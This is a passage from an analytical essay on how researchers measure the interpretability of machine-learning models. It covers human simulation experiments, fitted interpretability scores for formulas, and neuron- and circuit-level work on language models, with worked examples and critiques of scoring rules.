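People did better than chance at running all three kinds of model, but these percentages overstate how many could do the calculation. If everyone who could not do it guessed, only about 20% of people could run the network, compared with 27% for the logistic regression and 54% for the tree. Scoring yes-or-no answers also misses mistakes, because someone who made several errors on the worksheet still got full credit if the final number was on the correct side of 0.5.

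On the "what if" question, people did about as well as before with trees and logistic regressions but worse with networks, where they scored 54%. Guessing would produce a score at least this far from 50% only about 3% of the time, but the result was not significant after Slack and colleagues corrected for the 28 statistical tests they had considered. They therefore concluded that the networks were simulatable but that they had no evidence that people could foresee the effect of a small change, which does not show that people lacked the ability.

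The tree results are less informative about foresight because a person can answer a "what if" question about a tree by tracing a new path through the diagram, which is simulation again. Slack and colleagues note that people spent much less time on this second question with every model, and infer that they were not repeating the whole calculation. But people may also have been quicker because they already knew the diagram.

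### Scoring the same answers differently

The participants' totals for the networks look better if they are scored only on judging whether the change affects the output. Of the 930 people, 337 got both answers right, so 219 got only the first right, 162 got only the second right and 212 got both wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, those 212 also judged correctly whether the output would change. For example, if the network's output changes from yes to no and a participant answers no and then yes, she is wrong about both outputs but right that the output changes.

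Counted this way, 337 + 212 = 549 people, or 59%, correctly judged whether the change would alter the answer. Guessing would produce a result this high less than once in a million experiments. The same calculation gives 73% for trees and 65% for logistic regressions. So at least some people had some idea how the networks would respond to a small change, but the totals do not show whether this was true only of the smallest networks.

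The better rule depends on what the user needs to know. A lawyer who needs to know what rating her client would get without the missed hearing has to get the new answer right, which is what Slack and colleagues scored. If she only wants to know whether the missed hearing made a difference, the second rule measures her ability better, because it does not penalise her again for a mistake in the first calculation.

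The result also depends on the pass mark. Slack and colleagues count a model as simulatable if people beat guessing by a statistically significant margin. With 930 people and their correction for multiple tests, a score of about 55% is enough. With 10,000 people, 52% would be enough, and the networks would have passed the "what if" test with the same score of 54%. A model that hardly anyone can simulate could therefore pass in a large enough experiment. A significant margin is good evidence that some people can do the task, but a standard for simulatability would also have to specify what share of people should be able to do it.

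### Operation counts

Slack and colleagues also looked for a way to predict how hard a model is to run without testing people. They counted the operations that a computer program performs when it runs the model on a particular input. In a decision tree, the program does three things at each question: it fetches a value, checks whether it has reached a final answer, and makes the comparison. The final answer takes two more operations, so a path with *d* questions takes

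operations = 3*d* + 2

The operation count is 17 for a path with five questions and 32 for a path with ten. Like Lipton's second subtype of simulatability, it measures the work needed for one prediction, not the size of the model.

However, a program's work differs from a person's. A reader can see at a glance that a box in the diagram contains a final answer, and comparing two numbers takes her much less effort than multiplying −210.67 by 0.31, but each of these steps adds the same amount to the total.

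The number of operations predicted time fairly well. People took longer as it grew, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a network. It predicted accuracy less well. Accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose for trees, but showed no clear trend for logistic regressions or networks. Slack and colleagues suggest that their logistic regressions and networks may have covered too narrow a range, or that some people did not understand the worksheets. They had planned to include models with ten inputs but dropped them after a pilot study showed how long people took.

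Participants consistently failed both tasks on the largest networks, and the researchers suggest that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations. But no other type of model was tested at that size, and the operation counts for logistic regressions and networks did not overlap. The experiment therefore can't show whether people failed because of the number of operations or the type of model.

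### Slower but no less accurate

The difference between time and accuracy is even clearer in experiments with lists of if-then rules. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote rules by hand that supposedly came from a machine-learning system. The rules recommended meals or medicines for aliens, so participants again had no relevant knowledge. In three tasks, participants chose a recommendation that fitted the rules, checked one that the researchers supplied, and decided whether changing one fact about the alien would affect whether a recommendation was right.

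The researchers varied the number of rules from two to ten, the length of each rule, how often conditions recurred, and how many new concepts the reader had to learn. Each new concept added about six seconds to the response time and each extra rule about one second, while repeated conditions had no reliable effect. None of these variations had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people could spend longer on harder questions. The results therefore do not show that people can handle complicated rules as reliably as simple ones. In pilot studies, time limits made people much less accurate, because they submitted an answer as time ran out rather than risk giving none. The researchers expect that a time limit would have turned the differences in response time into differences in accuracy. Lipton's definition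 requires a person to finish in reasonable time, so a study without a time limit tests only part of it.

Lage and colleagues were also much stricter about whom they included. They recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because they excluded anyone who failed both sets of practice questions. They acknowledge that this may have raised accuracy. Slack and colleagues kept 93% of their participants and suspected that some of them had not understood the task. Requiring participants to pass a practice test would probably have raised their figures for logistic regressions and networks without any change to the models.

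Whether simulating a model is easier than answering a "what if" question about a change depends on the experiment's set-up. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, "what if" questions generally took longer than simulation and produced more mistakes. Lage and colleagues suggest that people first simulated the system and then considered the change. In Slack and colleagues' experiment, people answered the "what if" question faster than they completed the simulation, presumably because they had just run the model and could still see their calculations.

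Some rule lists gave a recurring combination of conditions its own name and definition, while others spelled it out each time. People were 8 to 13 seconds slower with the named version. Lage and colleagues suggest that the names may have made the rules harder to scan. Contrary to a common intuition, dividing a model into named parts may therefore make it slower to work through, at least when readers have only just learned the names.

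### Questions about formulas

Virgolin and colleagues tried to measure both proxies in the survey behind their score for formulas. They recruited 334 people through academic departments, Reddit and Twitter. Each person answered eight multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas, four on simulatability and four on decomposability. Slack and colleagues and Lage and colleagues did not set out to measure decomposability.

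One simulatability question used the formula

(5*x*₁ + 1) / cos(*x*₂ − 3.14)

with *x*₁ = 8 and *x*₂ = 6.28. Participants chose the closest output from −410, −41, 410 and −20.5. The top of the fraction is 41 and the cosine of 3.14 is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41. The options are far enough apart that a rough calculation is sufficient. In other simulatability questions, people chose the graph that matched a formula with one variable.

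One decomposability question asked how the function

5√sin(*x* − 3.14)

behaves as *x* goes from −1 to 1. Participants had to decide whether it stays within bounds and whether it always has a value. When *x* is positive, the sine is negative and has no real square root. Elsewhere in the range, the function never exceeds 5. The right answer is therefore that the function is bounded but not always defined. Other questions asked whether a function was ever zero or negative.

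Virgolin and colleagues arrived at these questions by treating variables as the important parts of a formula. They reasoned that someone who understands a variable's role should know how the function behaves when only that variable changes.

This matches Lipton's definition only loosely, because a participant can answer the question about the square root without saying what *x* stands for or why the formula contains a 5. The inputs are also anonymous, so no formula in the survey meets Lipton's definition, whatever the participants answer. The questions also don't isolate individual parts, since a person has to combine the subtraction, the sine and the square root to see that the function is undefined for positive *x*.

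The questions are closer to de Regt's criterion of recognising consequences without exact calculation. They also overlap with the simulatability questions, since both choosing the right graph and answering those questions require knowing how a function behaves over a range. For this reason alone, people who did well on one set would probably do well on the other, even if Lipton's two notions were barely related.

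### A fitted score for interpretability

Virgolin and colleagues used the answers to build a score that a computer could calculate for any formula. They grouped the answers by four features of the formulas and dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, which left 73 groups. For each group, they multiplied the share of correct answers by people's average confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. They then fitted a linear model to these results:

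score = 79.1 − 0.2*ℓ* − 0.5*n*₁ − 3.4*n*₂ − 4.5*n*₃

Here *ℓ* is the total number of variables, constants and operations, *n*₁ is the number of operations, and *n*₂ is the number of non-arithmetic operations, such as cosines. *n*₃ measures how deeply non-arithmetic operations are nested directly inside one another, as in sin(cos(*x*)).

One formula that their method found for predicting house values in Boston is *x*₁₃ − *x*₆. It has two variables and one operation, so *ℓ* = 3, *n*₁ = 1 and the other two features are zero. Its score is

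79.1 − 0.2 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 78.0

The formula with the cosine has ten elements, including five operations, one of which is not arithmetic. It scores 71.2 if a single cosine counts as no nesting and 66.7 if it counts as one level. Applying a cosine lowers the score by at least 4.1 points, compared with 0.9 for adding another variable.

The score of 78.0 slightly overstates how easy it is to predict a house value. The method fits each formula to the data by multiplying its result by one number and adding another, so the prediction is *a* + *b*(*x*₁₃ − *x*₆). The score does not count this extra multiplication and addition. It also does not depend on whether readers know what *x*₁₃ and *x*₆ are, which matters greatly for decomposability.

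Virgolin and colleagues fitted the model repeatedly, leaving out one group each time. It explained a little over half of the variation in the left-out groups (R² = 0.545), with an average error of 26%. This is reasonable for four simple features, but a small difference between two formulas' scores means little.

Multiplying by confidence can also give a higher score to a formula that fewer people answer correctly. Suppose 90% of people answer correctly about one formula with an average confidence of 0.4, while 60% answer correctly about another with a confidence of 0.8. The first gets 36 points and the second gets 48, even though four times as many people were wrong about the second. Virgolin and colleagues argue that less confident people are less sure they have interpreted the formula correctly. That is a reason to record confidence, but reporting it separately would show when people are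 confidently wrong.

Virgolin and colleagues pooled the answers to both kinds of question, assuming that both measured interpretability equally well. This is the most serious limitation for comparing the two proxies. If people could calculate a formula's output but not foresee its behaviour, its score would average the two results, so the score can't show whether simulatability and decomposability diverge. The survey data are public, so other researchers could fit a separate score for each proxy, though many groups would then have fewer than ten answers.

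On 13 datasets, searches that optimised the pooled score usually found more accurate formulas than searches that minimised length, when Virgolin and colleagues compared formulas at the same rank in each search's trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. They also judged the formulas from the pooled-score searches more interpretable by looking at them, but nobody tested whether people could work through those formulas.

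### Attempts to separate the two proxies

A follow-up by the same group does not separate the proxies either. In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) repeatedly showed 61 engineering students two formulas and asked which was more interpretable. The system learned each student's preferences and searched for formulas to match. On a scale where 0 means identical rankings and 1 means no relation, the average distance between two students' learned rankings was 0.13. The learned rankings were closer on average to the ranking by the earlier score (about 0.20) than to the ranking by length (0.25). However, a student might prefer a formula because it is easier to calculate, easier to explain or just shorter.

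In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) asked separate questions about a model's structure and the importance of its inputs. They showed 200 people explanations of decision trees or logistic regressions that predicted disease risk, and asked them to judge statements as true, false or impossible to infer. When people saw the model itself, 50% correctly judged a statement about its structure, which the researchers associate with simulatability. When people saw a bar chart of the inputs' importance, 68% correctly judged a statement about that importance, such as whether glucose was the most important input.

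The two groups of statements came with different displays, so the results don't show that people find parts easier to understand than whole models. Finding the longest bar in a chart is easier than interpreting an equation, and much easier than explaining what a weight means. Someone who ignored the third option and guessed would also score about 50%, since these statements were always true or false. Xuan and colleagues report that two earlier groups, led by Johan Huysmans and Andrew Bell, also asked about both outputs and the influence of inputs. Such questions cover only part of what Lipton meant by decomposability.

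Xuan and colleagues' other questions are more relevant to decomposability. The bar chart showed how much each input mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the risk. Fewer than 39% of people recognised that they could not infer the direction from the chart, and those who got this wrong were more confident than those who got it right. Testing only whether people could identify the most important input would have missed this misunderstanding, and weighting scores by confidence could have rewarded it.

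Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, measured individual parts more directly. They asked how much effort people need to read one of a GAM's curves. Fifty-seven people who had passed a graph-reading test rated curves from 1 (very, very low mental effort) to 9 (very, very high). The best predictor was the number of kinks, meaning places where the curve changes from rising to falling or the reverse:

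effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

Three types of GAM produced curves with 4, 6 and 50 kinks for the same input in the same dataset, for which the formula predicts efforts of 3.94, 4.40 and 7.14. The formula explained 86.4% of the variation in the curves' average ratings but did less well on individual judgements. When people chose which of two curves took more effort, its predictions matched 75% of their choices and contradicted 16%, with ties in the rest.

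Kruschel and colleagues carefully measured one obstacle to understanding a part of a model, the difficulty of reading its curve. But a curve can be easy to read and still hard to explain, like the flat stretch in the pneumonia model's heart-rate curve. They removed the labels from the curves to isolate the effect of shape, so their participants could not have explained what the curves meant. They also tested one curve at a time and acknowledge that reading several together may take more effort.

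Barbiero and colleagues propose a condition that could help test whether a model's inputs mean what their names suggest. If a change makes a person judge that an object is larger, the model's value for "size" should also rise, though the amount can differ. Researchers could check this by enlarging an apple in a picture and comparing the model's value with people's judgements. A mismatch would show that the input's name is misleading. A match would support only one part of decomposability.

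### How the scoring rules compare

These studies have no common scale:

| Study | Task | Score | Result of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack and colleagues | Run a model, then answer a "what if" question | Correct yes-or-no answers | 50% |
| Lage and colleagues | Apply rules, check an answer or judge the effect of a change | Correct answers, and response time for those who were right | 50% on the last two tasks |
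| Virgolin and colleagues | Choose one of four answers about a formula | Share correct multiplied by confidence | 25% multiplied by confidence |
| Xuan and colleagues | Judge a statement about an explanation | Correct answers, with confidence reported separately | 33% |
| Kruschel and colleagues | Rate a curve | Average effort from 1 to 9 | Not applicable |

Different ways of scoring simulatability can rank the same people in opposite orders. Suppose the correct result on a logistic regression worksheet is 0.52, which means yes. One person makes a small slip, gets 0.49 and answers no. Another makes several large mistakes, gets 0.95 and answers yes. Slack and colleagues' rule gives full credit to the second person and none to the first. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in an experiment mentioned by Virgolin and colleagues, instead measured how far people's estimates were from a model's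 output. By that measure, the first person's error is 0.03 and the second's is 0.43.

The yes-or-no rule suits outputs that lead to a decision, such as whether to release a defendant. But the size of the error is a better indication of whether someone carried out the model's calculations, as Lipton's definition requires. Researchers could easily report both.

### What a shared protocol would have to fix

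A protocol for simulatability would need to settle at least the following:

- Whether people run the model, choose from several outputs or check an output that someone else supplies.
- Which aids they may use. Slack and colleagues define simulation as something people do independently of a computer, but suggested that participants use Google's search bar for the last step. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) adds that earlier studies did not let people try a model on inputs of their own choice.
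- How long people have, and whether they should put speed or accuracy first.
- Who takes part, how much training they get and what disqualifies them.
- How researchers choose the inputs. Balancing the answers makes guessing easy to detect, but the resulting inputs may be unlike the ones people meet in practice.
- How large an error is acceptable, how to correct for guessing and what share of people must succeed.

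If people also receive explanations, researchers need to measure their accuracy without them first, as Hase and Bansal did.

Researchers could settle most of these points by convention. They might, for example, give people ten minutes and a pocket calculator, accept errors of up to 5% and require 80% of trained participants to succeed. Other researchers could disagree with those numbers and still compare their results, as long as everyone reported the same details.

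Decomposability is harder to measure than simulatability because someone also has to judge the explanations. A protocol could require real names for the inputs, choose parts at random and ask people what each one does and why. But a participant might say that asthma lowers the predicted risk in the pneumonia model because asthma protects people from pneumonia. She would be right about what the model does but wrong about why, and she would pass if markers checked only what each part does to the output. To catch the mistake, markers have to know how hospitals treated asthma patients, and for many models nobody has such knowledge about every part.

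## Whether understandable parts add up to an understandable model

Decomposability is so hard to test that it would help if researchers could infer it from simulatability. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey by Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, allows this inference because it ranks Lipton's levels of transparency so that every simulatable model is also decomposable.

People can easily work through the linear model with three anonymous inputs but can't explain its parts, so it is a counterexample to the ranking, which implies that every simulatable model is decomposable. An additive model with 1,000 clear curves is consistent with the ranking. People can explain any of its curves but would need hours to work through them all, so it is decomposable but not simulatable.

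The simplest way to rescue the ranking is to assume that the inputs mean something to the person who works through the model. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues might well accept this, because they define explainability relative to an audience, and an input with an anonymous name may be perfectly familiar to the engineer who collected the data. The assumption is nearly enough for linear models and decision trees, whose weights and questions refer directly to the inputs. It is not enough for neural networks, even tiny ones. Suppose a network that predicts reoffending has a hidden unit that computes

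*h* = max(0, 2*c* − 3*m* + 1)

where *c* is the number of earlier convictions and *m* is the number of missed court dates. For a defendant with two convictions and one missed date, *h* is 2. Both inputs are familiar and the calculation takes seconds, but twice someone's convictions minus three times their missed dates plus one has no obvious meaning.

The ranking therefore holds only under the stronger assumption that every weight and intermediate result also means something to the person. But a model that satisfies this assumption is decomposable whether or not anyone can work through it, so the ranking is not very useful.

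Even a decomposable model may be hard to understand as a whole, just as physicists struggle to explain the galaxies that form in a simulated universe. This is a particular problem in deep networks, because a unit's effect depends on how later units process its output.

### Choosing the parts of a neural network

Each calculation in a neural network is simple, however large the network is. *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (Anthropic, 2023) reports that the company's researchers understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why it produced the behaviour they saw. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares this to a physicist who knows every particle and force perfectly and can move each atom at will, but might still not understand the weather.

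Stating the arithmetic a part performs is not enough to understand it, so researchers look for parts whose role a person can describe, such as detecting references to Colorado. They disagree about what kind of part to look for.

In a neural network, the obvious part to try to understand is the neuron, a unit that outputs one number, called its activation. Researchers at Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many of them respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping groups of neurons.

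Many researchers instead train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, to learn a large set of features that describe the network's activity, with only a few active at once. But the number of features in use depends heavily on how many the researchers allow. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained some transcoders with room for about 4,000 features and others with room for 32,000, and the number in use rose roughly in proportion. This makes it hard to believe that all these features are real parts of the network.

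Bushnaq and colleagues prefer to divide the weights. Each of their pieces detects one pattern in the incoming numbers and adds one pattern to the outgoing ones. When they allowed their method eight times as many pieces, the number it used hardly changed. This is some evidence that the pieces reflect the network's structure, although the researchers could have missed a better way to divide it.

The evidence about neurons is mixed. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, neurons gave less complete and harder-to-understand explanations than principal components, the directions in which activity varies most. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that descriptions of language models in terms of neurons can be as sparse as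 those in terms of sparse-autoencoder features. The best parts to use may differ from one network to another.

### Whether every part has a label

People who say they understand a network's parts may mean that each part has a label, that the labels are accurate, or that the labelled parts together reproduce the network's behaviour. There is much more evidence for labels than for this last claim.

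The most optimistic estimate comes from Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer networks, and thinks that researchers misread the early examples of superposition. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now believes that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to both.

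The estimate depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata argues that neurons grow new uses during training as a branch grows twigs. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who knows this history can see that the three uses belong together, but someone who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" would not expect it to respond to "do it yourself". A neuron's uses can share a single origin and still need a fairly long label. Cammarata offers the percentages as a rough guide, acknowledging that they depend on how one treats weak activations and defines "one thing".

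*Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers still do not understand over 99.99% of what happens inside the best models. Hilton's figure does not necessarily conflict with Cammarata's, because researchers could recognise the main function of most neurons and still know very little about how the neurons work together.

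In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to a model's output, as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the name "John" more likely both when the text concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who labels this neuron by its triggers will find two unrelated functions, even though its effect is the same in both cases. An earlier automated description of its triggers did not mention John.

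### Whether the labels are accurate

An accurate label should let people predict how the part behaves. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI built a test on this idea. The language model GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. A simulator, also a language model, then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token (a word or part of a word) in a passage. The explanation scored higher the more closely these predictions tracked the real activations.

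This is forward simulation applied to a single part. As in the tests on whole models, predicting a neuron's output does not require knowing how the neuron calculates it, and a language model acting as the simulator may find shortcuts that a person would not use.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran several newer versions of the test on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and substituted activations that a model had simulated from the descriptions. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They then used the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

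The 95% figure may overstate how well the judge would do in practice. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 100, and the judge is right about 95% of passages of either kind. In 10,000 passages, the judge would pick out 95 of the 100 that make the neuron fire, but also 495 of the other 9,900, so only 16% of its picks would be correct. Random text is also an easy comparison. A judge could tell passages about Colorado from random ones without knowing whether the neuron responds to Colorado in particular or to any American state.

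Using the description to write a text that activates the neuron more strongly than any previous text is a tougher test, because a vague or mistaken description would probably fail. But success shows only that the description includes something that strongly activates the neuron, and the description may omit other triggers.

A stricter test comes from Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They labelled single weights. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to describe what those places had in common. The description took the form of a short program that marks where the weight should matter, such as near "called" or "shouted". They then restored the weight only at the marked places and calculated

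recovery = 1 − (*L*ₘ − *L*₀) / (*L*ₓ − *L*₀)

Here *L* is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. *L*₀ is the loss of the intact model, *L*ₓ the loss without the weight, and *L*ₘ the loss with the weight restored at the marked places. If these are 2.000, 2.010 and 2.002, recovery is 1 − 0.002/0.010 = 80%, so the label accounts for most of the weight's effect.

A label that marked every place in the text would recover the whole effect without explaining anything. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore rejected labels that marked more than half of the text. They also required that restoring the weight only at the marked places recover at least 75% of the effect, and that restoring it only at the unmarked places recover no more than 25%.

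The test covered two ordinary language models and two sparse ones, in which training had forced about 98–99% of the weights to zero. The table shows the share of sampled non-zero weights that passed.

| Model | Tested on the text used to write the label | Tested on new text | Reliably passed on ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
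| Ordinary, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Pythia-70m appeared to have 30 times as many interpretable weights when the labels were checked only on the original text as it did under the strictest test. The language model that wrote the labels proposed up to 100 for each weight, and with that many attempts, one will often fit a particular text by chance.

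The choice of what to count can change the result even more. The percentages leave out weights that are exactly zero. These weights have no effect, so their role is easy to explain, and counting them would make a sparse model more than 98% interpretable. The results for ordinary models also look very different from Cammarata's 90%, partly because a single weight in an ordinary model seems to be a much worse choice of part than a neuron.

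Labels can also miss a pattern that the labelling tool does not check for. Bushnaq and colleagues found two pieces of a network that tend to be active just after the first token of a text, whatever the text is about, a pattern their automatic labels had missed. Cammarata describes a neuron associated with the *Titanic* that seemed to have unrelated functions. It was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it examined only the preceding words.

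Some popular scores do not test labels. In intruder detection, a judge sees several texts that activate the same part and one that does not, and tries to pick out the one that does not. Bushnaq and colleagues used a version in which a random guess is right 20% of the time. Their parts scored much better when the researchers excluded cases in which a part had only slight importance. They defend the exclusion on the grounds that it hardly affected how well the parts reproduced the network. Still, a good score shows only that the texts have something in common. The label could describe it wrongly, and the shared topic might have little to do with the part's effect on the output.

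Neurons that researchers choose by their labels seem useful but imperfect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by their triggers and effects and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Whether the parts reproduce the network

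If researchers have found the right parts, they should be able to rebuild the network's behaviour from them. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with a small language model of 67 million parameters. They wrote each of its 24 main tables of weights, *W*, as a sum of simple pieces:

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

Each piece detects a pattern *v* in the incoming numbers and adds a pattern *u* to the outgoing ones. The method found 9,972 pieces in use across the network, and an average of 205 of them mattered at any one position in a text.

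The method also requires that switching off any combination of the unneeded pieces leaves the output unchanged. Only switching them all off together would be a weaker test, because two pieces might push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Removing both would then change nothing, even though each affects the output on its own.

To measure success, the researchers compared the rebuilt network's loss with the original network's loss at earlier stages of its training:

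| Version of the network | Loss | Share of the original's training needed to reach this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces fully on | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The rebuilt network has a loss of 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the original, and performs only as well as the original did after 12% of its training. Its predictions also move far from the original's when an algorithm searches for the most damaging way to adjust the unneeded pieces. The difference was 0.83 on a standard measure after 20 steps of searching and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues note that complete resistance to such a search might not be desirable, but they do not claim that their pieces resist it well.

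These results also help interpret a finding by Tigges and colleagues, who switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied and found that the loss rose by 2.9%. In Bushnaq and colleagues' model, the same percentage increase would bring the loss to about 2.79, which the original model reached somewhere between 27% and 82% of the way through its training. The comparison is rough because the two models are very different, but it suggests that a 2.9% increase could represent a substantial loss of ability.

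Neither experiment shows that the *labelled* parts reproduce the network. Bushnaq and colleagues rebuilt the network from its actual weights, so their results would be the same if every label were wrong. Tigges and colleagues switched off weak activations but kept the real activations of the remaining neurons. Their simulations used the descriptions, but to measure the damage from losing particular neurons rather than to rebuild the whole network.

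### A circuit that predicted a failure

The best evidence that labelled parts can explain behaviour comes from narrow tasks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained sparse language models on Python code. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do the task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

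One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron is active at any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the quoted text, the model uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the type of mark from the second. Across the tasks, the models still performed well when the researchers froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation, and performed badly when they removed only the circuit.

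Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. If the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, the average is 0.1 for a flat list of 10 tokens and 0.2 for a nested list of the same length. But the average is only 0.05 for a nested list of 40 tokens, so the model should treat that list as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted that the full model would make this mistake on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made it too.

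This result meets Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's standard better than a high score for individual labels would, because the researchers used their knowledge of how the parts combine to answer a new what-if question correctly. But they chose the three circuits they interpreted by hand for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that freezing parts at their average values is an imperfect test of whether a circuit describes what the model really does.

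Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Anthropic's interpretability team, which long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them, has also changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says one reason is the need for help with present-day safety work, but does not say that decomposition has failed.

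### What would settle the question

Researchers could test whether the labels on a network's parts contain enough information to reproduce its behaviour by replacing every part with a simulation based only on its label, then running the whole network on new texts. If they do, the outputs should closely match the original's. As a control, they could shuffle the labels among the parts, which should make the match much worse. They should also include texts chosen to expose mistakes, since small errors in many labels could add up in unusual cases.

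Two different procedures can give the same answers, so matching outputs would not be quite enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires an explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activations at each layer. Researchers could check explanatory faithfulness by comparing the simulated and real activations throughout the network.

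Even if every neuron had a perfect label, there might be too many labels for anyone to use. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep the increase in loss to 2.9%. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one second per label, a person would need about 79 hours to read the labels for a single token in the largest model.

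## Whether people who can simulate a model also make better use of it

People usually want to understand a model so that they can use it well, which means relying on it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. If simulatability tracks this kind of understanding, people who simulate a model well should be better at judging when to rely on it and should catch more of its mistakes.

The views of understanding differ on whether to expect people who can simulate a model to make better use of it. On the prediction view, a judge who can predict every rating from the points table should be well placed to notice when it gives a defendant an unreasonable rating. But if most people who can simulate a model are like the clerk with his worksheet, they will not notice such ratings.

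### Predicting apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 online participants, registering their hypotheses in advance. Participants predicted the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. The simpler version of the model was

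price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

in dollars. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives $1,015,000, which participants saw as $1.0 million. The other version kept these three numbers and added terms for six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. It gives $957,560 for the same apartment, which also rounds to $1.0 million. With one exception, the researchers used only apartments for which the two rounded predictions agreed.

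Some participants had a model with two inputs and others had one with eight. Half of each set saw the model's coefficients and half saw only its predictions, which made four groups. Everyone could see all eight facts about each apartment. Since the predictions were the same, any difference in behaviour between these four groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model. A fifth group had no model.

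In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the selling price themselves. This produced three measures. Simulation error is the distance between a person's guess and the model's prediction. Deviation is the distance between the model's prediction and the person's own estimate, so people who follow the model closely have a low deviation. The third measure is the deviation on apartments where the model makes a large mistake. A high deviation is good in these cases because it means the person has corrected the model.

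People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model simulated it best. Judging from the reported statistics, their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than everyone else's, a large difference. People who saw all eight coefficients did worst, even compared with people who saw none. As with the weights that change sign, one of the eight may have confused them, because the model subtracted money for each extra room to offset the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms.

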